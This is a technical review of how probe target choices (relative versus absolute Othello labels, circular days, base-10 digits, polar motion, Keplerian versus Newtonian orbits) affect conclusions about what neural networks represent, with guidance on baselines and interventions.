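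The choice of labels probably mattered for this result. A neuron might respond when one square is empty, the next is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine", so that a move along that line is legal. With relative labels, this is one rule with three conditions. With absolute labels, it becomes two rules, one for each player, and each needs a fourth condition specifying whose turn it is. A decision tree limited to four successive questions would then have less room for other conditions, and some neurons might no longer appear to follow a simple rule. Singh and colleagues compared decision trees with two other kinds of model, but gave all of them relative features.

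Relative labels make it harder to study how the board changes from move to move, because discs that a move leaves alone still switch between "mine" and "theirs" when the player to move changes. *From States to Dynamics* plots how strongly a probe favours "mine" over "theirs" before and after a move, and these unchanged discs jump from one side of the plot to the other. The paper notes that the jumps are a result of the labelling convention, not a finding about the network.

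### Games with other rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on several variants of Othello. In one, a move flips only the two outermost discs it encloses. In another, a move removes enclosed discs instead of flipping them, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Linear probes on relative labels could decode the board in every variant, although they did less well in early layers and in networks trained on two games at once. Chawla and colleagues credit Yuan and Søgaard (2025) with replicating the Othello findings across architectures.

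These results show that relative labels work in a range of networks, but they don't show that absolute labels fail in the same networks, which is the other half of the paired test. Testing absolute labels would be especially useful in the variant that removes discs. Discs in that variant never change colour, so colour would be easier to track than in ordinary Othello, but the legal moves still depend on which discs belong to the player to move. If absolute labels failed there too, the need to predict moves for both players would be a better explanation than the difficulty of tracking flips.

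### What the paired design isolates

In the Othello comparisons, both linear probes use the same network's activations and have the same number of weights, so the gap of up to 25 points can't be due to a better network or a more powerful probe. It also can't be due to missing information, since the two-layer probes recover colour from the same activations.

But changing the labels also changes the task, and one task could be easier for reasons unrelated to the network. A simple function of the moves might predict ownership better than it predicts colour. To find out how much of the 99% accuracy is due to the network, researchers need to train probes on the input alone with both sets of labels.

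The published comparisons also lack a two-layer probe on relative labels. The best linear probe still gets 0.4% of squares wrong. If a two-layer probe eliminated most of those errors, some of the ownership information would be encoded nonlinearly. If it did no better, the errors would more likely come from the network sometimes representing the board incorrectly.

High accuracy on relative labels is also consistent with the network storing "belongs to the player who moved last" rather than "belongs to the player to move". As long as the players alternate, each disc belongs to exactly one of the two, so both variables give the same labels with the names swapped, and a linear probe reads them equally well. They differ only when a player has to pass and the opponent moves twice in a row, so researchers would need to score probes separately on those positions to tell them apart.

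## The same effect with numbers, cycles and planetary orbits

In Othello, the two labelings differ by a sign that depends on whose turn it is. Other world states have descriptions that differ by more than a sign. A number can be described by its value or its digits, a weekday by its place in a list or in a cycle, and a velocity by its two components or by its speed and direction. For each, linear probes have done well with one description and worse with another.

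As in Othello, some of these comparisons probe the same activations and change only how the labels express the same information. In others, the researchers also changed the network or probed for different information, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

### Weekdays on a circle

Language models often arrange the days of the week in order around a circle in activation space. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports such circles for both days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

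Number the days from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, and suppose that the activations contain u = cos(2πk/7) along one direction and v = sin(2πk/7) along another. A linear probe can read the cosine and the sine perfectly, but it can't read k. Going round the circle, any weighted sum of u and v rises for half the way and falls for the other half, whereas k rises all the way and then drops from 6 to 0 in one step. If the days are equally common, the best linear fit is

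k ≈ 3 − u − 2.08v.

| Day | k | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 |

This fit has an R² of 0.66, and rounding it gives the right answer only for Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday.

The problem is that the probe has to output a single number. A linear probe with seven classes can give each day j the score cos(2πj/7)·u + sin(2πj/7)·v. This equals the cosine of the angle between day j and the true day, so the true day always gets the highest score. All these targets simply relabel the same seven days, but the circle looks nonlinear if the target is a number from 0 to 6, and linear if it is a cosine and a sine or a choice among seven classes.

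An early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. It started a discussion among researchers about the difference between nonlinear and multi-dimensional features, and the final title is narrower. In a footnote, they explain that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

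The circle could also encode a finer target, the time within the week, with Tuesday evening lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this: phrases about the time of day shifted a weekday's activations towards the neighbouring days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found that they were small. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, while clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did.

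99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Moving a weekday's activations halfway towards the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a separate "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours. The model seems to store the day and the hour as two variables, with only seven meaningful positions on the circle.

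A high score from a linear probe for the weekly clock would not show that the network represents time continuously. If the activations contained the day but nothing about the hour, the probe would still reach an R² of about 0.93 for the cosine and sine of the clock's angle, because the day alone narrows the angle to a seventh of the circle.

It is also uncertain what models use these circles for. Engels and colleagues report interventions suggesting that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B compute with them when adding days or months. But Gupta and colleagues cite later work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), which found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for the computation.

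### Reading a number digit by digit

Digits form a cycle too, because 0 follows 9 in counting. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first examined the mistakes that Llama 3 8B makes in addition. When the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit, often not the last. If the model stored each number as a position along a line, small amounts of noise should mostly produce answers slightly too high or too low.

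Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the integers up to 2000, one at a time, and probed the activations at the last token. They wrote each number in some base b and mapped each digit t to a point on a circle:

t → (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)).

For each digit position, they used 1,800 of the numbers to fit two weighted sums of the activations to these coordinates. They then tested the fit on the 200 held-out numbers by converting the angle of each predicted point back into a digit, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right.

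In base 10, this worked for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over layers from the third onwards. In base 2000, where the value is a single "digit" on one large circle, it worked for less than 1%. Both probes used the same activations, and the digits contain the same information as the value, so here too, changing the base only relabels the target.

However, the base-2000 task requires far more precision. Neighbouring digits on a ten-point circle are 36° apart, so the probe can be off by up to 18° and still give the right digit. On the large circle, neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart, so an error of 0.1° gives the wrong number. The probe would therefore fail even if the network stored the value on a single circle with a little noise. The base-10 probe also has up to eight weighted sums, compared with two for base 2000.

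Bases 9 and 11 are a fairer comparison with base 10 because they need as many digits for numbers up to 2000, and their circles allow errors of 20° and 16°. But accuracy in bases other than 10 was typically no higher than 20%. Difficulty can't explain a gap that large, so base 10 must match something about how the models store numbers.

Base 5 came second, though well behind base 10, probably because 5 divides 10. The last base-5 digit depends only on the last decimal digit, the last two base-5 digits depend only on the last two decimal digits, and so on. In base 7, even the last digit depends on all the decimal digits.

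The way the models split up text doesn't alone explain the base-10 result. Mistral has a separate token for each digit, but Llama has a single token for every number from 0 to 999. Levy and Geva also tested the Llama probes on number words from "zero" to "fifty", which the probes had not been trained on. The probes got 68.6% right at the best layer.

Levy and Geva edited these circles to test whether the model uses them. Reversing the sign of both coordinates moves a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 and drops any carry. Reversing the tens digit of 375 should therefore give 325. They made this edit at layer 3 of Llama while it processed prompts such as "375 + 0 =".

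| Edited digit | Exactly the intended number | Exact or close |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" roughly means the answer was off by at most one step of the edited digit. A random number from 0 to 999 would be that close about 20% of the time for hundreds, 2% for tens and 0.3% for units, so the results for tens and units are more impressive. A comparable edit along a linear direction for the number's value produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

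The circles therefore affect the model's answers, but most edits missed their exact target. The edits were also unusually strong, since Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed coordinates by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may hold other copies of the number, or that some of the information had moved on before layer 3.

### One digit, four probes

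Levy and Geva mention that linear probes were less effective than circular ones, but they concentrate on the circular results. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, made this comparison directly. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and probed the activations at the equals sign for the first digit of the answer that the model was about to give. Four kinds of probe tried to read this one digit:

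- a linear regression that predicts the digit as a number and rounds it
- a circular probe that reads an angle from two weighted sums
- a linear classifier with ten classes
- a two-layer classifier with 512 hidden units

The regression did poorly at every layer. The other three probes improved with depth and levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five layers. All four probes used the same data and activations, so this comparison is as clean as the one in Othello.

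The geometry of the circle predicts this result. For ten equally common digits spaced evenly around a circle, the best linear prediction of the digit has an R² of 0.63, and it misses every digit by at least half a unit. Rounding therefore gives almost no correct answers, even though the ten-class linear probe classifies every digit correctly. Overfitting may have widened the gap, because the probes had only 560 training examples.

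The regression's failure also suggests that the ten digits share a small number of dimensions in the network. If they pointed in ten independent directions, a weighted sum could assign any value to each digit, and the regression would work as well as the classifier.

The linear classifier's result rules out the conclusion that the network encodes the digit nonlinearly, which a researcher might have drawn from the regression and the two-layer classifier alone. In a second experiment, the model solved word problems step by step. The two classifiers again reached about 92%, but the circular probe reached only about 85%. Here, the circle seems to miss some information that a linear classifier can use.

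### Sinusoidal probes for whole numbers

A linear classifier with one class per number learns nothing about numbers that are missing from its training data. This matters in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025), which probes input embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents tokens before any processing. Each model has only one such vector for each number from 0 to 999, so the probes had to be tested on numbers left out of their training.

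Their solution gives each number n the score

score(n) = q(n)·(Wx),

where x is the embedding, W forms 100 weighted sums of it, and q(n) is a learned mixture of sine and cosine waves evaluated at n. Since the waves have a value at every n, the probe has weights for unseen numbers as well.

This sinusoidal probe recovered almost every held-out number in nearly all the models, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters. It consistently beat a linear regression on the value, a regression on its logarithm and a probe of the same form that used binary digits instead of waves. When the team shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, the probe's accuracy fell to zero, so it was not producing the pattern by itself.

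Kadlčík and colleagues present this as evidence against an earlier claim that models encode numbers linearly. But for any n, the score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so the sinusoidal probe is a linear classifier with a constraint on its weights. A linear probe can easily recover a number's value as one of a thousand linked classes, but not as a single quantity.

The sinusoidal probe did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little sign of waves. Yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so it must represent numbers well enough to add them. It's not clear which target, if any, would reveal that representation.

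In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings until the probe read them correctly, and the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment is small, but it suggests the model relies on the pattern the probe detects.

A follow-up paper, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), extended the method to every layer and to numbers in ordinary text. Its sinusoidal probes got over 90% of held-out numbers right in most cases tested, and did worst at the first and last layers. The same kind of probe also recovered days and months left out of the training data. In all six models it got 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months right, and it always missed the first item in the list, even when the team reversed the order. Štefánik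 and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot in the probe at zero, which is another way the numbering of a target can affect the score.

But periodic patterns in the embeddings don't guarantee that a linear probe will work. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same text and found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers in every network. They then trained linear classifiers to predict each number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, scoring them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For division by 10, which gives the last digit, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored no better than chance, although its period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

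The difference is how much the embeddings vary for other reasons. When the pattern is strong, numbers ending in different digits have clearly different average embeddings. But if numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13 and 23, spread widely around their average along the directions where the averages differ, the groups overlap and no linear classifier can separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen however strong the pattern is. So the same kind of probe, trained on the same labels, can easily recover the digit from one network and fail on another.

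### Speed and direction in video models

Motion can be described in Cartesian terms, as horizontal and vertical velocity, or in polar terms, as speed and direction. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) compared these targets in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of networks that learn from video by filling in hidden parts. They made 392 short videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, and trained linear probes at every layer.

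The probes could read speed from the earliest layers. Direction became readable only about a third of the way through the network, and the Cartesian components improved at the same depth. Direction is an angle that wraps around like the days of the week, so the team used its cosine and sine as targets.

The two descriptions are related by a product, as colour and ownership are in Othello. If s is the speed and θ the direction, the horizontal component is s·cos θ. Unlike the turn variable, speed is never negative, so the product reduces a linear probe's accuracy much less. Suppose a network stored s, cos θ and sin θ along separate directions. The best linear prediction of s·cos θ would be the average speed times cos θ. The ball's speeds range evenly from 1 to 7 metres per second, which gives this prediction an R² of 4²/20 = 0.8. A Cartesian probe would appear to work fairly well even though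 the network stored only polar variables.

Speed is a better test. If a network stored only the two velocity components, a linear probe for speed would have an R² of zero, because every direction in the videos appears as often as its opposite. The early layers must therefore contain something closer to speed. Joseph and colleagues conclude that a polar description fits the networks better than a Cartesian one.

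The Cartesian and polar pairs of targets contain the same information, but speed alone contains less. Speed may also be easier to compute, since the amount of change between frames depends on it. Its early success could therefore reflect either how the network stores motion or how easy speed is to compute. Changing direction along a single probe's axis hardly affected what the probes read out afterwards, and Joseph and colleagues had to edit dozens of dimensions together to control direction. The cosine and sine are good targets for reading direction, but the network stores information about it in more than two dimensions.

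### Force and ellipses in planetary orbits

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton explained them by a force that depends on distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's explanation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted held-out positions with an R² above 0.9999.

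The researchers continued training the network on small datasets and studied how it generalized, rather than using ordinary probes. After training on examples of the gravitational force, the network predicted other cases poorly. The researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three did not involve distance.

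Vafa and colleagues chose this method partly because of Othello. They point out that the results of standard probes depend on how the researcher writes down the board, whereas their method depends only on whether two inputs lead to the same state. That description of their method is true of the version they used for board games, but the choice of variables still matters for orbits. There, the small datasets contained linear functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and such functions are generally not linear in the parameters of an ellipse.

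Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the input format. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens with randomly initialised embeddings, so neighbouring positions began with unrelated embeddings. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such an imprecise representation of position can't work out distances, let alone forces.

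The tokens are numbered bins, though, much like a language model's number tokens, whose embeddings linear regression also captured poorly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network could store the map nonlinearly. A sinusoidal probe could test whether the map is really blurred or only appears blurred under linear regression.

They then trained new transformers on simpler data, in which single planets follow elliptical orbits and coordinates are ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Some networks received only the last 2 positions, others up to 100. They used linear probes to look for the force (its size and two components) and the shape and orientation of the ellipse (its two half-axes and a vector along its long axis).

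| Network | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Context of 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Context of 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues describe the first network as Newtonian and the second as Keplerian. Between these extremes, as the context grew longer, the ellipse gradually became easier to read from the network and the force became harder to read. The Keplerian networks also predicted orbits more accurately over many steps.

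This resembles the Othello result but differs in two ways. First, the two rows describe separately trained networks, so comparing them shows an effect of context length, not of labels. Second, the targets within each row contain different information, and neither can be converted into the other. The force depends only on where the planet is now, while the ellipse parameters stay the same throughout the orbit and don't determine where on it the planet is.

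Force and position, on the other hand, are relabellings of each other. In this dataset the force points towards the sun and has size 1/r², where r is the planet's distance from the sun, so each determines the other. The long-context network receives the planet's position directly, so missing information can't explain its lower score for force. The network has not computed the force in a form that a linear probe can read precisely.

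The gap between an R² of 0.9 and one of 0.999 matters here, because a linear probe for 1/r² can score fairly well even if the network stores only r. If r were spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, the probe would reach an R² of 0.75. Liu and colleagues don't report how well the probes do on the raw coordinates or on untrained networks, so it's unclear how far 0.9 is above such a baseline. They also report the best score across all layers for each target, and they probed many related quantities, such as 1/a² for the half-axis a, which makes it easier to find a high score by chance.

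A closer counterpart to the Othello test would probe one trained network for two complete descriptions of the planet's motion. One would be its position and velocity, and the other its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel. Each can be calculated from the other, so a difference in the probes' scores would reflect only the form in which the network stores the orbit.

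## What a failed linear probe shows

A failed linear probe shows only that training did not find a weighted sum of one set of activations that predicts one set of labels. Researchers often go further and conclude that the network doesn't represent the variable, or that it represents it nonlinearly. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly, but linear probes later succeeded with different labels.

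In their survey, Lee and colleagues warn against concluding that information is absent because a linear probe fails to find it. They describe work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, so the linear probes had missed some of the structure.

### Six explanations for a failure

| Explanation | Observation that would point to it |
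|---|---|
| The activations lack the information | Linear and nonlinear probes both fail, but the same probes succeed on another network given the same inputs |
| The network encodes a different target variable | A linear probe succeeds on the same activations after a change of labels |
| The researcher probed the wrong layer or position | The same kind of probe succeeds elsewhere in the network with the same labels |
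| The probe had too little training | Accuracy on held-out data keeps rising as the researcher adds training examples |
| Too many features share the same dimensions | The probe does well when few other features are active and worse when many are |
| The code is truly nonlinear | A nonlinear probe succeeds, and linear probes still fail after the researcher has checked for everything above |

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, describes a case where the information is probably missing. The inputs were sequences of two types of bracket. Some networks learned to predict the type of the innermost bracket still open, and others learned to predict a two-class version of how deeply the brackets were nested. Jiang probed both groups for the type of the innermost open bracket. In the test cases, neither the token counts nor the last four tokens gave any clue to the answer, so baselines using them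 scored exactly 50%. After the third of a transformer's four layers, linear probes scored 96% on the first group and 56% on the second, while nonlinear probes scored 97% and 53%. The second group apparently did not keep track of bracket types, which its task did not require.

A probe can score poorly because the input doesn't fully determine the target. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated studies, which requires estimating how much the true effects differ from study to study. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² for this quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The highest R² possible from the input also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40. The probe reached about 85% of that maximum both times, so the drop doesn't show that the network's representation got worse.

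The layer can matter just as much. Jiang trained networks to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones so far. In an LSTM, linear probes scored 55%, 57% and 60% after the first three layers and 100% after the fourth. The position in the sequence matters too. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports results for probes that predict which letter a vision-language model chooses on a multiple-choice question. At the position where the model produces its answer, these probes beat those trained on random labels by more than 25 percentage points. At an earlier stage, where the model takes its own internal vectors as input, the margin was under 10 points.

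An undertrained probe can miss a nonlinear encoding as well as a linear one. Pranjal Garg trained probes on Othello-GPT with about 4,700 positions per square. The nonlinear probe for absolute labels scored 89%, almost 10 points below the best result of Nanda and colleagues, who used far more data. The linear probe for relative labels lost only about one point.

The amount of data a probe needs also depends on its target. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) found that probes for harmful or high-stakes conversations came close to their best scores with 80 synthetic examples, while a probe for instructions needed several hundred. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) use a small pilot study to estimate how many examples are needed to compare two probes. However, more data will not help if the classes have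 equal average activations.

### Crowded features

A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose the activations are a weighted sum of features, z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ. A linear probe with weights bᵢ then returns

ẑᵢ = z₁⟨bᵢ, a₁⟩ + … + zₘ⟨bᵢ, aₘ⟩.

To read feature i, the probe needs ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ to be close to 1 and the other products, which Garg and colleagues call interference, to be close to 0. Each of these other products may be small, but the errors add up when many features are active at once. A nonlinear method can do better by searching for a small set of active features that together produce the observed activations.

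Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimate how many more dimensions linear recovery could need than nonlinear recovery. For m possible features with k active at once, nonlinear recovery takes roughly k·ln(m/k) dimensions, and linear recovery takes roughly (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k). With a million features and 100 active, that is about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear. A typical transformer has about 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures are only rough.

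A researcher could confirm crowding by recovering the feature with a nonlinear method of this kind, but the method requires the features' directions. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues recovered features almost perfectly when they supplied the true directions, but when the directions had to be learned from data, recovery failed as the number of features grew.

Crowding is unlikely to explain why the colour probes failed in Othello. Ownership and occupancy for 64 squares, plus the turn variable, need at most 129 directions, and Othello-GPT has 512 dimensions. Li and colleagues had also probed every layer and used nonlinear probes to show that the information was present. The main remaining explanations were a nonlinear code and the choice of labels.

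### An input floor for Othello

The linear colour probes labelled only 75% to 80% of squares correctly, but even this low score might suggest that the network tracks colour on part of the board. Pranjal Garg tested this by measuring how well simple facts about the moves predict the board without the network.

The test uses two reference points. The floor is the best score a predictor can reach from a restricted description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score it can reach from the full input. If R_H is the probe's score on the activations, then

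normalized score = (R_H − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the restricted description, and 1 means it recovers everything the input determines. For Othello, the ceiling is 1.

Pranjal Garg used three descriptions, each of which adds to the one before.

| What the predictor knows | Floor, absolute labels | Floor, relative labels |
|---|---|---|
| The move number and the square's position | 0.62 | 0.62 |
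| Also whether one of the last four moves filled the square, who made it, and how far away the latest move was | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago | 0.80 | 0.81 |

None of these predictors simulates flips. The richest description amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed sides.

On 1,000 random games, the linear probe for absolute labels scored 0.74. Measured against the highest floor, this gives

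(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

The linear probe for relative labels scored 0.986, which rounds to 0.99:

(0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93.

Pranjal Garg's unrounded figures give 0.92, so this probe covers about 92% of the available range.

The colour probe, with 75% accuracy, had therefore not partly decoded the board. A predictor that uses only who placed each disc and ignores flips does better, getting 64% of the discs right, while the colour probe gets only about 52% right if all its errors fall on occupied squares.

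This floor comes from boosted decision trees, which are more flexible than a linear probe, but the normalized score for absolute labels stays below zero with a linear predictor too. The floor drops to 0.762 and the score rises to −0.07. The linear floor is probably lower because the description records who placed each disc relative to the player to move, and a linear predictor can't convert that to colour.

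Activations can also contain new information when a probe on them scores below the floor, if they have lost some facts about disc placement but gained others about flips. To check for this, Pranjal Garg trained one linear probe on the description alone and another on the description and the activations together. Adding the activations raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989 for relative labels but left it almost unchanged for absolute labels, at 0.767 compared with 0.768.

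The gain of −0.001 applies only to weighted sums. The nonlinear probe for absolute labels scored 0.89, or 45% of the available range, so the activations contain information about colour that depends on flips. Pranjal Garg treats the 45% as a lower bound because the probes had little training data. On the same scale, the 98.7% reported by Nanda and colleagues for their nonlinear probe would be about 93%, almost the same as the linear probe's result for ownership.

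When a baseline's accuracy is close to the maximum achievable, a probe's success or failure is weak evidence about what the model represents. Pranjal Garg reanalysed probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the wording of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. These results therefore don't establish whether the chatbot builds a model of its user.

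### A network with random weights

For a different reference point, Li and colleagues trained the same probes, with absolute labels, on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights.

| Best accuracy across layers | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Trained on random games | 79.6% | 98.3% |

A random network can still carry information about which moves have occurred, and its scores are close to the roughly 73.5% that a probe would get from occupancy alone. Training raised the linear score by only 6 points but the nonlinear score by 24.

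These scores also show why a failed nonlinear probe can't prove that information is missing. If the random network preserves the order of the moves, its activations determine the whole board, yet a two-layer probe still gets a quarter of the squares wrong.

The much lower random-network scores of Nanda and colleagues are not a useful baseline, because always answering "empty" would do better.

Linear probes can also score very well on random networks. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) encoded pairs of numbers as random cosine waves and passed them through an untrained network. With about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered the original numbers almost perfectly. They prove that a large enough set of random features makes a broad class of targets linearly readable. The baseline therefore has to be a probe for the same target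 on a random network of the same size.

### When a nonlinear probe succeeds

When a nonlinear probe succeeds, researchers can make the opposite mistake and conclude that the network must have computed the variable. The probe may have computed it from simpler parts, as a two-layer probe can do with colour in Othello.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this mistake the readout fallacy. They studied networks that estimate a quantity from two noisy signals. The ideal estimate depends on a probability distribution over the possible values, and earlier decoding tests had suggested that such networks represent this distribution. But a network that only copied its inputs would pass the same tests, because a powerful probe could compute the distribution from the copies.

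Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also tested whether they could still decode the raw inputs. They could, so they concluded that the networks had mostly recoded their inputs. This test can be too strict, since a network might compute a variable and still keep its inputs. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker standard, which requires only that a linear probe can read the distribution.

For Othello, the nonlinear probe did poorly on the random network. If it could compute the flips from a record of the moves, it should have done well there, unless random weights scramble the moves too badly for it to use. The trained network therefore probably tracks the flips. The probe could still have done the final multiplication by turn, so its success on the trained network is good evidence that the network keeps track of the board but weak evidence that it represents colour.

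A common safeguard is the control task, which Barez and colleagues trace to Hewitt and Liang (2019). The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. The difference, called selectivity, is small if the probe succeeds mainly by memorizing.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used this control in a study of vectors that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. The researchers tried to decode the answers at layers where linear methods had failed, for 12 tasks in each of 6 models. In 5 of the 72 combinations, only a two-layer decoder succeeded. It appeared to succeed in six other cases, but the researchers counted those as failures because it also did well on the control labels.

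A control task would not detect a probe that multiplies ownership by turn. Random labels have no connection to either variable, so the probe would do badly on them and its selectivity would be high. A better check is to limit what the probe can compute, for example to the single product of two linear readings that Lee and Kondor tested. If such a probe matched the two-layer probe on colour, the researcher would know that the probe had added the multiplication, and could examine the two readings separately.

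### How to word a negative result

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes that when an experiment tests whether a model uses a particular cue, a negative result supports only the conclusion "not established", and only for the intervention, location, output and strength tested. For a probe, the corresponding details are the target variable, the probe family, the layer and position, and the data, including the number of training examples. A report should give the input floor and the random-network score next to the result so readers can tell whether a low score reflects partial success or none.

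Li and colleagues wrote that any internal representation of the board state "does not have a simple linear form". A narrower claim would have been: "We trained linear probes to label squares black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move, after each of Othello-GPT's eight layers. On random legal games, the probes mislabelled at least 20.4% of squares, compared with at least 26.7% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Two-layer probes mislabelled as few as 1.7%." The discovery that linear probes work with relative labels would not have contradicted this narrower claim.

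## Interventions under rival target variables

A probe can show that a variable is readable from a network's activations, but testing whether the network uses that variable requires an intervention. In Othello, edits through a nonlinear colour probe and edits along linear ownership directions both worked almost perfectly, so a successful edit alone doesn't show which variables the network uses.

### Two ways to edit the board

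Li and colleagues wanted Othello-GPT to treat one disc as if it had the other colour. They ran the network on a partial game up to a chosen layer and took the activations x at the latest move. They then kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

L is the probe's cross-entropy loss with the edited board B′ as the correct answer, and α sets the size of each step. After enough steps, the nonlinear probe outputs the new colour.

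The network then computes its next layer, which also draws on earlier positions that still encode the old board. In one example, this layer turned the edited disc back to its original colour. The team therefore repeated the edit at every later layer, and got the best results when this meant editing five layers. Starting earlier meant editing layers that did not yet encode the board reliably, while starting later left the network too little computation to adapt its moves.

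Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with one addition per layer, x′ = x + αw, where w is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square. The moves changed only when they edited enough layers, perhaps because information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream. In earlier trials, Nanda reversed the ownership component at a single layer. This worked in several positions, but he had to adjust the strength, and the newly legal moves got less probability than the others.

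Both teams scored 1,000 cases, each consisting of a partial game and a change to one square. If the edited board has N legal moves, the score is the number of illegal moves among the network's N highest-ranked moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it adds two errors.

| Average errors | No edit | Gradient edit, nonlinear colour probe | Vector addition, linear ownership probe |
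|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.10 errors means one wrong move in every 20 cases, because each wrong move counts as two errors. The two methods are about equally good at flipping pieces, and vector addition is better at erasing them. Empty squares have the same label under both schemes, so the advantage in erasing is not evidence that the model encodes ownership rather than colour.

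Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could reach. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network could apply the rules to positions unlike any in its training.

### Why editing through a colour probe worked

Before finding the linear directions, Nanda took the successful gradient edits as moderate evidence for a nonlinear code, because the network seemed to directly use something that only a nonlinear probe could find.

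Gradient descent through a nonlinear probe changes the variables the probe reads, so an edit meant to change a disc's colour can mostly change its ownership instead. Suppose the probe computes colour from ownership m and turn p, using the two-ReLU formula c = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1. With Black to move (p = 1) and a disc that is mine (m = 1), the probe outputs black. To make it output white, gradient descent must lower m + p from 2 to 0. It makes the larger change to the variable that the activations encode on a smaller scale. If the turn variable has twice the scale of ownership, m falls by 1.6 and p by 0.4. The disc's ownership value is then −0.6, so the network would probably treat it as the opponent's.

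This example assumes a particular probe and particular scales. One could test the explanation on Othello-GPT by measuring how far the gradient edits move the activations along the ownership directions.

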